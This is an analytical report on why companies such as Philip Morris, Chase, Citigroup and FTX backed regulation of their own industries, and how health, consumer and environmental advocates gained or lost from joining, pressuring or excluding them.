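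Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, had explained the reasoning in a confidential paper in 1998. Under existing law, the FDA had to ban any drug or medical device that was not safe and effective, and no cigarette could pass that test. Berlind feared "a new Prohibition". According to Landman, a researcher who specialized in tobacco industry documents, Berlind recommended a separate system for cigarettes that would let adults keep smoking as long as they knew the risk. The government would keep manufacturers from making cigarettes more dangerous than necessary.

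In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone argue that the company supported regulation mainly to improve its image. They found about 3,000 relevant documents, mostly from 2000 and 2001. Steve Parrish, the executive in charge of corporate affairs, told the board in March 2001 that regulation was part of a plan to make Philip Morris a normal, legitimate company again. In a company poll that month, 50 percent of adults viewed Philip Morris unfavorably, but only 35 percent did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. Executives also thought that some regulation was inevitable and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would pass a milder law than a later Democratic Congress would.

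A better image could also help Philip Morris in court. The Justice Department had sued the industry for racketeering, and the company cited its support for regulation as proof that it had changed. It was particularly determined to keep a 1965 law that barred states from requiring their own warning labels, because courts had read it as also blocking some lawsuits by smokers. When Senate staff drafted a bill that would repeal this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill the bill.

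The company's competitors suspected another motive. Philip Morris sold about half of all American cigarettes, and Marlboro was by far the leading brand. Limits on advertising would make it harder for smaller brands to win over Marlboro smokers, and a large company could more easily bear the cost of dealing with a regulator. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009) argues that the bill could give Philip Morris an advantage over other companies. Alan Blum, a doctor who studied the industry, suggested renaming the bill the "Marlboro Protection Act".

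This may explain why the other manufacturers fought the bill, but the documents that McDaniel and Malone describe deal much more with image than with market share. They also show that the company found its competitors' opposition useful. A Philip Morris lawyer told a member of Congress that "it's actually a good thing for the other companies to be opposed", because nobody could then call the bill pro-tobacco. The disagreement among manufacturers therefore made the bill Philip Morris preferred look tougher than it was.

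### How health groups and the company came to support one bill

At first, Philip Morris's announcement did not divide the large health groups. In March 2000, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids announced that five of them, including ENACT's organizer and three of its main members, would take the company seriously if it accepted the FDA provisions of the 1998 Senate bill, which they called the minimum. In June 2001, the cancer, heart and lung groups and the Campaign attacked a House bill that Philip Morris favored, because the bill would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes taste unappealing. They feared that a company could cite any fall in smoking as proof that the FDA had spoiled the taste.

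Philip Morris tried to make its position look moderate. In one poll, its researchers first asked voters whether they wanted no further regulation of tobacco or regulation that would nearly end the industry. They then described a compromise resembling the company's proposals, and 70 percent found it acceptable. Berlind accused groups that opposed the company's preferred bills of wanting "the most radical, extreme kind" of regulation. Slavitt had recommended this tactic in 1996, but the groups stayed together.

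The situation changed when the Campaign began to negotiate with Philip Morris. The secret talks began in November 2001, according to an editorial by Givel quoted in PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation*. It also quotes a 2004 Roll Call article, which reported that the two sides kept the talks from even their closest allies and met at least once to settle wording acceptable to both. In 2004 the Campaign, the three health charities and Philip Morris all supported a bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine. The Senate passed it, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it. When a Philip Morris executive later described the health organizations as partners, they demanded that the company stop doing so.

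Both sides had made concessions. McDaniel and Malone note that many provisions of the 2004 bill differed from those in the bills Philip Morris had backed in 2001. The company had given up some important demands, including its limit on changes to taste. But in 2000 Myers had asked whether the company would accept an FDA with the power to require that nicotine "be reduced or eliminated", and the compromise did not let the FDA eliminate it. The advocates had therefore gained some strength but had also been partly co-opted.

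The groups that supported the bill were the best known in American public health. Givel's *FDA legislation* lists the Campaign and the heart, lung and cancer organizations among the regular supporters of the bills introduced from 2004 on. The two sides had changed since 1997, when the American Lung Association and Kessler, who now endorsed the bill, had both refused any deal on immunity. The main objection in 1997 had been to general immunity for the companies, which the new bill did not give them.

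Opponents included Glantz, Blum, Landman and Michael Siegel, a professor of public health at Boston University. Their objections went well beyond distrust of the company:

- FDA oversight might make smokers think that cigarettes had become safer. In Philip Morris's own poll, 63 percent of Americans agreed that it would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.
- Removing individual chemicals might not save lives. The industry had tried for years to make a safer cigarette, without much success.
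- The FDA had no experience with tobacco and was already struggling with its other work. Its commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, raised the same concern.
- A joint campaign would make Philip Morris respectable when, in Glantz's view, the industry was losing its legitimacy.

The bill also banned candy and fruit flavors in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which most African American smokers preferred. In May 2008 the National African American Tobacco Prevention Network withdrew its support, mainly because of this exemption. Siegel (2008), in *NAATPN Withdraws Support for FDA Tobacco Legislation*, called the network the first group to leave the coalition the Campaign had assembled. Siegel was one of the bill's harshest critics, so he had no reason to play down defections. This suggests that for four years the opposition consisted mainly of individual experts and groups that had never joined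 the coalition, which made the split smaller than the one in 1997, though still bitter.

### What the 2009 Act allowed and withheld

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009, with 79 votes in the Senate. It gave the FDA authority over how companies make, label and market tobacco products, and charged the industry fees to pay for the work. Comparing it with what Philip Morris had wanted in 2000 and 2001 shows a mixed result:

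| Issue | What Philip Morris had wanted | The 2009 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | FDA may not remove it entirely | FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
| Taste | No changes that make cigarettes unappealing | No such limit on the FDA |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the pack | Text and pictures on the top half of the front and back |
| Words such as "light" | Companies may keep using them | Companies need FDA permission |
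| Claims of reduced risk | Judge by the benefit to individual smokers | Companies must also show a benefit to the whole population |
| Marketing | Limits on advertising that children see; freedom to reach adults | Restores most of the FDA's 1996 restrictions and lets it add more, within free-speech law |
| State law | Keep the 1965 law on warning labels | Keeps it for labels, but lets states limit when, where and how companies advertise |

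Philip Morris got what it wanted on nicotine and most of what it wanted on state law. It lost on taste, warnings, "light" cigarettes and reduced-risk claims. Yet Siegel (2005), in *New Study Shows Proposed FDA Legislation is Philip Morris' Dream Come True*, reported Givel's finding that the bill before Congress in 2005 was "compatible with almost all" of the company's core principles. Both assessments can be right, because the principles were broader than the specific demands. The company's most basic aim was for adults to still be able to buy cigarettes that contained nicotine. Under the Act, only Congress could ban cigarettes, so the FDA could not bring about the new prohibition that Berlind had feared.

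The Act also stopped the FDA from raising the minimum age for buying cigarettes above 18. Congress itself raised it to 21 in 2019. Despite the menthol exemption, the FDA could still ban menthol later.

Under the Act, states lost the power to set their own standards for what goes into a cigarette, but they could still tax tobacco, restrict smoking and control sales. Massachusetts used its power over sales to end the sale of menthol cigarettes in 2020, and California did the same in 2022. Groups that wanted stricter rules than the Act's could therefore keep pursuing them in the states, except on product design.

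### What the FDA has done since

The Act required picture warnings, but American cigarette packs still do not have them. The FDA issued nine in 2011, but cigarette companies sued on free-speech grounds, and a federal appeals court struck the warnings down in 2012. The agency issued 11 new ones in 2020, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, and the companies sued again. Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule* reported that another appeals court upheld a delay in August 2026 because the FDA had probably exceeded its authority by creating two new warnings.

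The FDA did not propose a ban on menthol cigarettes until 2022, 13 years after the Act. The Biden administration never completed the rule, and the Trump administration withdrew it in January 2025. Just before President Biden left office that month, the FDA also proposed cutting the nicotine in cigarettes to a level too low to keep most people addicted. The proposal had not become a rule by the end of 2025, and the agency is unlikely to adopt it soon, given its more relaxed approach to other tobacco products in 2026. Federal law therefore still allows menthol cigarettes and sets no limit on nicotine.

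Companies also need the FDA's permission to sell new tobacco products, and the agency has applied this requirement to e-cigarettes since 2016. In May 2026 it issued guidelines that allow more unauthorized e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches to be sold. The decision surprised senior officials in the agency's tobacco center, according to the Associated Press's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice (2026) reported in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* that the change could bring hundreds more products to market.

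In September the FDA (2026) said it would consider changing its approval process, and cited a lawsuit in Texas. Subsidiaries of Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, and R.J. Reynolds are challenging the rule that governs the process. They complain that the FDA takes years longer than the law allows while illegal Chinese products flood the market, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*. The complaint about delays has some basis, since Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes how the agency has a huge backlog and routinely misses the deadline.

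The company that asked for FDA regulation and the competitor that fought it are now on the same side. This looks like the return to opposition that Vormedal and Meckling expect from strategic supporters once the pressure on them eases. But it is weak evidence of such a return, because the subsidiaries are attacking how the FDA reviews new products, which is different from asking Congress to repeal the Act.

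### The case for accepting the company's support

In 1998, Glantz recommended that advocates rely on the FDA's existing tobacco rule and avoid Congress. He did not expect the Supreme Court to overturn the rule, but he said that FDA authority was the one thing only national legislation could provide. After the Court's ruling in 2000, only Congress could give the FDA authority over tobacco, so supporters of the 2009 Act could reasonably answer that his preferred strategy was no longer available.

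They could also point to the votes, though the comparison overstates the company's influence. In 1998, when all the major manufacturers were opposed, a bill that included FDA regulation failed with 57 votes. In 2009, when the largest company was in favor, 79 senators supported a bill. But the 1998 bill would also have raised the cigarette tax by $1.10, which made it easy to attack, and Democrats had gained many seats by 2009. They might have passed a similar law over Philip Morris's objections, but advocates negotiating in 2001 could not have counted on that.

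Kessler wrote that the bill was strong and "would significantly advance the public health". Siegel disagreed, telling a Senate committee that the countless lives its supporters spoke of could not be counted "because they do not exist". He said supporters had never estimated how many lives the bill would save.

The FDA's record supports Siegel's doubts more than Kessler's confidence, at least on menthol, nicotine and warnings. But much of the delay came from courts and from administrations that chose not to act, and a bill without Philip Morris's support would have faced the same courts and presidents. The Act ended the use of "light" and "mild" on cigarette packs, terms that had misled smokers for decades and that the company had fought to keep. It also gave the FDA powers that a future administration could use without another vote in Congress, though not the power to eliminate nicotine.

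The supporters' case is much weaker on the secrecy of the talks. They could have asked other groups what they thought about menthol before agreeing to a text. Philip Morris might have walked away, but the advocates would then have known what they had to give up for its support.

### How much of the division did the company cause?

Philip Morris did not create the disagreement among advocates, who had argued in 1997 about whether to make deals with the industry and had divided along similar lines in the 1980s. The company's announcement in 2000 did not immediately widen the disagreement either, since the large health groups responded with joint demands. If a company's support were enough to split a coalition, the split should have appeared in the next two years, when Philip Morris was spending heavily on publicity.

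The public quarrel came after the Campaign had negotiated a text on behalf of a movement that had not chosen it to do so. Myers had done much the same in 1997, so some of the anger was probably about him. But the later deal required a willing company, and its terms gave people new reasons to object. Siegel wrote that the menthol exemption was apparently a compromise to protect Philip Morris. If so, the coalition lost a member as a direct result of the company's support. Philip Morris therefore went beyond planning a split and widened an existing one, mainly by offering terms that some advocates were ready to accept.

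It is less certain that Philip Morris divided health groups deliberately. In 1996, Slavitt advised working with moderates and isolating everyone else, and the FDA negotiations had this effect. Landman concluded that the split was happening "just as PM planned". But a company that only wanted a mild law would also have negotiated with the group most willing to compromise. Philip Morris had several good reasons to want the law, so the result doesn't show whether dividing its opponents was a goal or a welcome side effect.

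A European case shows that a tobacco company can depart from its industry's position without dividing health groups. From 2007 to 2009, the European Union debated a recommendation on smoke-free public places. Most tobacco companies asked for exemptions, but Philip Morris International, then the overseas arm of the same corporation, supported a ban on smoking in general indoor public spaces. It asked for an exemption only for products that do not burn. In *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy*, Weishaar, Amos and Collin (2015) used organizations' submissions and websites to map which ones worked together. They found a group of 64 health-related organizations, all of which supported comprehensive rules, and a separate group of 24 opponents linked to the tobacco industry. Philip Morris International belonged to neither group. However, the recommendation was not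 binding, so the company had little to offer health groups in a negotiation, and the groups had little to disagree about among themselves.

Health groups can also divide without a company offering them a deal. In 2014 and 2015 Scotland consulted on a law to regulate e-cigarettes. Some health experts hoped smokers would switch to e-cigarettes, while others worried about their harms and did not want people to vape where they could not smoke. Weishaar, Ikegwuonu and colleagues (2019), in *E-Cigarettes*, analyzed submissions from 90 health-focused organizations and interviewed 18 people from such organizations. Interviewees described the debate as "antagonistic" and "a bit tribal". In 2014 opposing groups of experts had each written to the head of the World Health Organization. *Public health round-up* reported that the WHO later refused to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which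 Philip Morris International funded.

The organizations agreed on more than the interviewees' descriptions suggest. They supported a minimum age for buying e-cigarettes and partly agreed on restricting advertising. They disagreed mainly about how harmful e-cigarettes were and whether to allow vaping in public places. Weishaar and colleagues think the groups may have missed chances to campaign together where they agreed.

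Tobacco companies had some part in this dispute, because several of them sold e-cigarettes and promoted them as a way to reduce harm. But the Scottish groups were divided over a real health question on which the evidence was limited. American advocates also disagreed about real questions, including whether removing chemicals from cigarettes would save any lives and whether to accept a law that did not ban menthol. Critics who blame Philip Morris for the whole quarrel understate how serious those questions were.

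## What do banks and crypto firms that backed regulation show?

DuPont and Philip Morris each had about half of their American market, so each could considerably weaken its industry's opposition by dropping out. Banks and crypto exchanges tend to have several rivals of similar size, which can keep resisting a rule after one company accepts it. In 1933 the head of Chase National Bank won a stricter banking law than the bill's main sponsor wanted. In 2009 Citigroup endorsed a mortgage bill that then failed in the Senate. In 2022 the crypto exchange FTX supported a bill in Congress, angered much of its industry, and went bankrupt soon afterward.

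### Winthrop Aldrich and the Banking Act of 1933

In the 1920s, large American commercial banks sold stocks and bonds to the public through sister companies called securities affiliates. Senator Carter Glass of Virginia blamed this business for drawing banks into speculation, and in 1930 he introduced the first of several bills to separate it from taking deposits and making loans. The Senate passed one of the bills 54 to 9 on January 25, 1933, but the House did not act before Congress adjourned on March 4.

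Meanwhile, a U.S. Senate investigation was making bankers even more unpopular. *Stock Exchange Practices*, the investigation's final report, describes how National City Bank signed up its employees to buy its stock at $200 or more a share just after the crash of 1929. By February 1933 the shares were worth $40, and the bank was still holding employees to the contracts. National City's chairman resigned that month.

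On March 7, his successor announced that National City would give up its securities affiliate. The next day, Winthrop Aldrich of Chase endorsed the Glass bill and said it did not go far enough. According to Tabarrok's *Separation of Commercial and Investment Banking* (1998), Aldrich wanted private banks to face the same regulation as commercial banks and to have to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. He also wanted to bar anyone from being a director of both a bank and a securities firm.

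All three demands threatened J.P. Morgan and Company, the most powerful private bank in the country. If U.S. Steel wanted to raise money by selling bonds, Morgan could borrow from a friendly commercial bank to buy the whole issue, then resell the bonds to investors. U.S. Steel could deposit the proceeds in another friendly bank until it needed them. Half of Morgan's twenty partners were directors of at least one commercial bank, which made such loans easier to arrange. Securities firms without these connections struggled to borrow enough to compete.

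Many bankers called Aldrich's announcement a "betrayal". He had also broken with people at his own bank, since Chase's former leader, Albert Wiggin, and the chairman of its board had been among the loudest critics of separation. But old rivalries already divided the industry. A.P. Giannini, a California banker who believed Morgan had kept him from gaining influence at National City, also supported the reforms and lobbied to move power from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to Washington.

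Glass did not want to regulate private bankers. He was a close friend of the Morgan partner Russell Leffingwell, and his earlier drafts had applied the separation only to national banks, which operate under federal charters. Aldrich spent much of March lobbying in Washington, and the secretary of commerce wrote to Glass supporting Aldrich's position. Glass reluctantly let Aldrich draft two of the main sections. Section 21 barred deposit-taking institutions from underwriting securities, and Section 32 barred shared directors. Glass later told Leffingwell that President Roosevelt had forced him to accept the provision against Morgan.

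The House passed its version of the bill by 262 votes to 19 in May, and Roosevelt signed the Banking Act on June 16. The act gave banks one year to separate from their affiliates, whereas the bill the Senate passed in January had allowed five. J.P. Morgan and Company later split in two, Time reported. One part kept the commercial bank and the other went back into securities.

### Did Aldrich want reform or an advantage over Morgan?

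Aldrich was the brother-in-law of John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had large interests in Chase and a long rivalry with Morgan. Ferguson's *From Normalcy to New Deal* (1984) explains Roosevelt's policies partly by conflicts among business groups and describes Aldrich's lobbying on the banking law as "vast". Tabarrok develops the argument as a case of raising rivals' costs, since separation was costly for Chase but much more costly for Morgan.

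Chase's accounts support this explanation. By June 1933 its securities affiliate had set aside about $120 million for losses, more than five times the total dividends it had ever paid. Aldrich was therefore offering to give up a business that had recently done badly, while Morgan stood to lose the connections its business depended on.

Tabarrok suggests that Aldrich's support had another benefit, diverting investigators from Chase to Morgan. Business Week said as much at the time, and Tabarrok writes that the investigation of Chase "was quickly dropped". But the U.S. Senate report shows that it was only delayed, by about seven months. Wiggin testified about Chase's affiliate for several days in October 1933. The committee learned that trading pools involving the affiliate had bought and sold about $860 million of Chase's own stock between 1928 and 1932. Aldrich told the senators that Chase's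 new management was absolutely opposed to such trading.

Aldrich's later conduct suggests that his support was genuine, meaning that he expected Chase to be better off with the law. In November 1933, after the Act took effect, he asked the committee for a more complete separation, according to the Southland Times' *American Banking* (1933). Ferguson reports that when Morgan later sought to repeal the separation, Aldrich blocked the attempt. He had to accept a shift of power within the Federal Reserve from New York to Washington. A strategic supporter would probably have welcomed repeal.

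Aldrich's influence on the law is much clearer in its provisions on private banks and shared directors than in its separation plan. The bill's sponsor did not want those provisions, and they entered the text after Aldrich asked for them and helped to write them. Few companies that support regulation leave such clear evidence of their influence. A speech published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2017), which regulates national banks, traced the idea for the Act's sweeping reforms to Aldrich. That cannot be true of separation, which Glass had proposed in 1930 and the Senate had approved six weeks before Aldrich spoke. *The Rise and Fall of Glass-Steagall* describes the separation plan as "assured of passage" and attributes it partly to the investigation.

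Aldrich also asked for more than the existing bill, so supporters of a strong law had no weaker alternative to argue about. Their main risk was that a strict rule might hurt Morgan without making banks safer. Tabarrok cites the economist Eugene White's finding that national banks without securities affiliates were four times as likely to fail between 1930 and 1933 as banks with them. Banks with affiliates were generally larger, which may explain much of the difference. Still, a company trying to weaken a rival has little reason to care whether a rule achieves its public purpose, so advocates have to check this themselves.

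### Citigroup and the mortgage bill of 2009

By early 2009, millions of Americans owed more on their mortgages than their homes were worth. Senator Dick Durbin and Representative John Conyers proposed to let bankruptcy judges change the terms of these loans, a power known as cramdown. If a family owed $300,000 on a house worth $200,000, a judge could reduce the mortgage to $200,000, lower the interest rate or give the family longer to pay. Judges could already do this for a vacation home but not for a main home, according to Mortgage News Daily's *CITI Drops Opposition to Cramdown*.

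Banks had defeated similar proposals before. In 2008, Citigroup fought cramdown in an industry coalition with Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. On January 8, 2009, it became the first major mortgage lender to agree to support Durbin's bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lender agrees to loan changes* (2009), which described the earlier opposition as "fierce and unified".

Citigroup obtained concessions in return for endorsing the bill. The bill would let judges change only existing mortgages, as Aspen Public Radio (2009) reported, and borrowers would have to contact their lender about a reduction before filing for bankruptcy. Durbin and Senator Charles Schumer acknowledged that they had won the company's endorsement by softening an earlier version, according to The Washington Times (2009).

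Limiting cramdown to existing mortgages also weakened the banks' main public argument, that it would raise borrowing costs for all home buyers. A lender has less reason to charge new customers more if judges cannot reduce what those customers owe. Lenders could still worry that Congress would extend the power in the next crisis. Advocates gave up fairly little with this concession, because the families in danger of losing their homes already had their mortgages.

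CU Times (2009) reported that the Consumer Federation of America and four other advocacy groups praised Citigroup for changing sides, and that the president of the Center for Responsible Lending called the bank's announcement "a real milestone". The groups had accepted a weaker bill, but it still did what they most wanted, and the compromise does not seem to have divided them.

The bill's supporters hoped other lenders would soon follow. ABA Journal's *Big Lender OKs Plan to Let Bankruptcy Judges Reduce Mortgage Balances* cited a Washington Post report that Citigroup's support was likely to persuade other big banks to drop their opposition. The supporters had some reason for optimism, since home builders had just dropped their long opposition because foreclosures were ruining the market for new houses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Durbin thought enough moderate Republicans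 and reluctant Democrats would support the bill if more banks and trade associations changed sides.

But the other large banks did not endorse it. Credit unions, which are customer-owned lenders, also kept fighting it through their two national associations. The senators had wanted to put cramdown in the economic stimulus package, where it would have been hard to vote against, but Congress passed the stimulus without it in February. In March the House passed a housing bill that included cramdown by 234 votes to 191.

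The Senate considered it on April 30. The Congressional Record shows that Durbin offered it as an amendment to another housing bill, with Schumer and the banking committee chairman among the cosponsors, and that the Senate set aside four hours for debate. The amendment needed 60 votes and failed, 45 to 51. No Republican voted for it, and twelve Democrats voted no.

### Why was one bank not enough?

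Citigroup's situation made its support less persuasive. The company had received $45 billion in federal aid, as CU Times noted, so other lenders could say it was in no position to refuse the new Democratic government. The bill also seemed likely to pass when Citigroup endorsed it, since Democrats had just enlarged their majorities and many people expected cramdown to be a priority. Both facts suggest that the support was strategic, as do the concessions. But Citigroup may simply have expected to recover more from reduced mortgages than from foreclosures.

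Citigroup could speak with authority only about its own loans. Even after Citigroup's endorsement, a credit union that had lent carefully could object that it was about to pay for big banks' mistakes. Credit unions and small banks also have customers in every state, so they could lobby senators who had no particular reason to listen to a New York bank.

The Senate's 60-vote requirement made these opponents more powerful. Supporters needed almost every Democrat and some Republicans, so the lenders only had to keep a minority of senators on their side. Aldrich had faced much easier conditions, because the Senate had already voted for separation by a large margin, the president wanted a law, and Aldrich only needed to make it stricter.

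Advocates might have done better to offer to exclude future mortgages only if several large lenders or a national trade association endorsed the bill. Citigroup might then have refused to go first, which would have left the bill with no supporter among the major banks. But by agreeing to the terms in January, the sponsors weakened the bill in exchange for one company's support and had less to offer the others.

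Citigroup's support may still have helped the bill in the House, although the Democrats' larger majority could also explain that vote. The loss in the Senate shows that a split within an industry can stay small, as it did when twelve oil and gas companies broke with the rest of their industry over methane rules.

### FTX and the crypto bill of 2022

Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act in August 2022. It would have given the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees markets in futures and similar contracts, authority over trading in bitcoin and probably ether, the two largest cryptocurrencies. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was the industry's best-known supporter of the bill. FTX was a centralized exchange, meaning it held customers' money and crypto while they traded.

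In decentralized finance, or DeFi, people trade through software that runs on a shared network, and in principle no company holds their assets. Software cannot easily register with a regulator or hire compliance staff, as a centralized exchange can. When a draft of the bill leaked in mid-October, many people thought it might amount to a ban on DeFi, according to Fintech Nexus. DeFi supporters argued that the bill favored exchanges like FTX, The Block reported in *DeFi advocates push back against FTX-backed crypto bill*.

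Bankers made the same charge against Aldrich, and it is plausible for the same reason. FTX would have had to pay for compliance, but some of its competitors might have had to shut down. Bankman-Fried denied that this was the aim and said the bill's "core goal" was to settle how a regulated company could connect with decentralized systems.

On October 19, he made the quarrel worse by publishing his own proposed standards for the industry. Haig's *SBF Replies to 'Constructive Feedback' on His Regulatory Proposals* describes the document as having "roiled" DeFi. His proposals included having crypto companies respect the US Treasury's sanctions lists. Erik Voorhees, the founder of a rival trading platform, called this "unbecoming" and said that nobody who believed in an open economy could support it. The Block quoted another crypto founder who urged people to boycott FTX. Critics also attacked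 Coinbase, a large American exchange, for supporting the bill.

Within about a week, Bankman-Fried had revised some of his proposals and withdrawn others, according to Blockworks' *Sam Bankman-Fried Backtracks on Crypto Regulatory Framework*. In a live debate with Voorhees, he promised not to "push against the community's strategy". His peers had therefore persuaded him to soften his position before Congress acted on the bill. Crypto traders can move their money to another exchange in minutes, so a boycott threatened FTX more than other bankers' disapproval had threatened Chase.

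Consumer advocates had different objections. Many preferred the Securities and Exchange Commission as the main crypto regulator because it was larger and had more experience protecting small investors. They suspected companies wanted the CFTC because they expected it to be less strict. FTX's support did little to reassure them, because a company's enthusiasm for a regulator can be a reason to distrust the choice.

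### What FTX's collapse did to the bill

FTX began to fail in early November and filed for bankruptcy on November 11. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud over the misuse of customers' money. Some supporters had hoped to pass the bill between the November elections and the start of the new Congress, according to Fortune (2022). Congress never voted on the bill, and it expired in January 2023.

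FTX's collapse was a strong argument for regulating exchanges, because a rule to keep customers' assets separate from a company's own money addresses what went wrong there. But it also made this bill hard to defend, because opponents could ask why Congress should pass a law that the head of FTX had promoted, and whether his company had shaped its details. The text was no worse than it had been in October, but legislators who cannot judge every clause often rely on who supports a bill, and his support, which had seemed impressive, was now embarrassing.

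Philip Morris already had a terrible reputation when health groups began to negotiate with it, so the groups could decide in advance whether its support was worth the criticism. FTX's allies were caught by surprise when its good reputation disappeared in about a week, after Bankman-Fried had spent months building relationships in Washington. Kristin Smith, who led a crypto trade group, pointed out that he had not been the industry's only voice there, but she conceded that his fall was "obviously a setback in terms of the industry's reputation".

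DeFi supporters already opposed the bill, consumer advocates were unenthusiastic, and very little time was left, so FTX's failure alone can't be said to have killed it. But the bill's sponsors would have been in a stronger position if consumer groups had been its most visible supporters, or if the sponsors could have shown that each important clause came from someone other than FTX.

The case also shows that a company's support for rules can be poor evidence of good conduct. Bankman-Fried campaigned for a consumer protection law while his company was misusing its customers' money. Advocates who work with an insider firm therefore need audits or other independent checks on its behavior, especially if they plan to hold it up as an example.

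### When do other industries defend banks?

A company that breaks with its own industry may also face opposition from companies in other industries. Pagliari and Young (2015), in *Capital United?*, studied when businesses defend industries other than their own. They collected 19,597 letters that companies and other groups sent in response to 630 regulatory proposals between 1998 and 2013. The proposals concerned finance, energy, agriculture, pharmaceuticals and telecommunications, and came from the European Union and five countries, including the United States and Britain.

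For each proposal, Pagliari and Young counted the "outsiders", meaning businesses outside the industry facing regulation. A chemical company that wrote about a banking rule was an outsider, while a carmaker's lending arm counted as part of finance. They then took a random sample of 193 proposals and read up to four letters from the industry and up to four from outsiders on each. They recorded whether each writer asked for a stricter rule, a looser rule or no change, and compared the industry's positions with the outsiders'. A proposal scored high on business unity if many outsiders wrote and agreed with the industry, and zero if no outsiders wrote.

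Finance had the highest average score. Outsiders who wrote about drug regulation also tended to agree with the industry, but few wrote. Energy attracted even more outsiders than finance, but they agreed with the industry less often. Finance still scored higher than the other industries after Pagliari and Young adjusted for public attention to the industry, the kind of agency involved and how far the proposal had advanced, though not significantly higher than energy. They also found no clear sign that the financial crisis had changed how much businesses supported one another.

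Pagliari and Young tested whether other companies defend banks because they need loans and fear that regulation will make loans more expensive. They found no clear difference in support between the European Union and the United States, although European companies rely more on banks. In 2011 bank credit provided 13 percent of outside funding for American companies and 50 percent for German ones. An industry's share of the economy predicted support better, but it did not explain the differences within finance.

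Pagliari and Young argue in LSE Business Review's *When the business community unites as a lobbying force* (2015) that this support helps explain why finance so often gets its way. But their study does not measure who won, and the earlier research on European Union laws found no clear sign that business did better when it was united. Pagliari and Young's study also does not examine what happens when a bank changes sides, so its relevance to a lone defector is an inference. A bank that endorses a rule probably leaves behind a larger group of opponents than a drug company would, because manufacturers and general business associations may keep defending the other banks. Its endorsement shows that banks disagree, but legislators may still hear from many employers who say the rule will hurt them.

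The mortgage bill does not fit this explanation neatly. Home builders, who were outsiders in Pagliari and Young's sense, dropped their opposition at about the same time as Citigroup, so the banks lost an important ally as well as a fellow bank. The remaining lenders and their associations still had enough Senate support to win. Advocates who recruit a bank's customers may therefore weaken the opposition without defeating it if most of the banks stay united.

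## What happens when advocates join, pressure or exclude a company that supports rules?

Advocates can write a joint proposal with a company that supports regulation, refuse to deal with it, or accept its help on one measure while campaigning against it on another. Environmental groups that negotiated with large American companies got a climate bill through the House of Representatives in 2009 but lost in the Senate. Health bodies avoided ties to Philip Morris International by refusing to deal with it, but they also turned away from a foundation with nearly $1 billion to spend. Clear examples of pressuring a company while accepting its help are rarer, because few groups have the resources to do both.

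### Joining: the US Climate Action Partnership

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) grew out of talks between the heads of General Electric, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the World Resources Institute. It launched publicly in January 2007. Two years later it had 26 corporate members and five environmental ones, according to NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009). The companies included General Electric, DuPont, Duke Energy, Alcoa, Shell, BP and ConocoPhillips. The environmental members were EDF, NRDC, the World Resources Institute, the Nature Conservancy and the Pew Center on Global Climate Change.

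*The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013) describes how the U.S. Climate Action Partnership worked. Members paid up to $100,000 a year and had to involve their chief executives. Their staff met at a mediation firm's offices in Washington, and every decision required consensus. The companies expected Congress to act and wanted to influence the result. "You're either at the table or on the menu," said Michael Parr, a DuPont lobbyist. They became even more eager to influence legislation in April 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law. They preferred a single federal market in emission permits that would override both EPA and state rules.

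Many of these companies also belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, the National Association of Manufacturers or the US Chamber of Commerce, all of which opposed climate legislation. Choi also notes that several Chamber members joined USCAP while the Chamber was fighting the bill. A company could therefore help draft the bill through USCAP while helping to fund a business group's campaign against it.

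For two years USCAP's members agreed on little beyond general principles. When the Senate considered a cap-and-trade bill in 2008, only six of the companies and three of the environmental groups supported it. But on January 15, 2009, USCAP published a 24-page blueprint for cutting emissions by up to 80 percent below their 2005 level by 2050, with most of the cuts coming late. Companies would get many of their permits free at first. They could also use offsets, paying for emission cuts elsewhere instead of making their own.

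The National Wildlife Federation, a sixth environmental member, left before the blueprint came out because it wanted something stronger and thought it was too early to compromise. The other groups had some reason to compromise early, since the *Summary Overview* from C2ES (the Pew Center's later name) describes the blueprint as a response to federal policymakers who had asked for a detailed consensus. Still, the other groups' position surprised Henry Waxman, the Democrat whose committee would write the House bill. He urged Fred Krupp, EDF's president, to push for deeper cuts. Krupp answered that the companies would be flexible about cuts if they got free permits, and Waxman wondered why an environmentalist was making the industry's argument.

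The environmental members initially wanted emissions in 2020 to be 25 to 40 percent below their 1990 level. The House bill required them to be 17 percent below their 2005 level. Because emissions were nearly 20 percent higher in 2005 than in 1990, the bill would only have returned them to roughly their 1990 level, which was close to what Barack Obama had proposed as a candidate.

Obama had also promised to auction every permit, but the bill gave away 85 percent of them. Free permits don't raise the limit on total emissions, so this concession mostly cost the public money. Offsets were a bigger risk to the climate, because a company could keep polluting by paying for cuts elsewhere that might have happened anyway.

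The House passed the bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Neither chamber had passed a comprehensive limit on carbon emissions before. Eight Republicans voted for it, and it would have failed without them.

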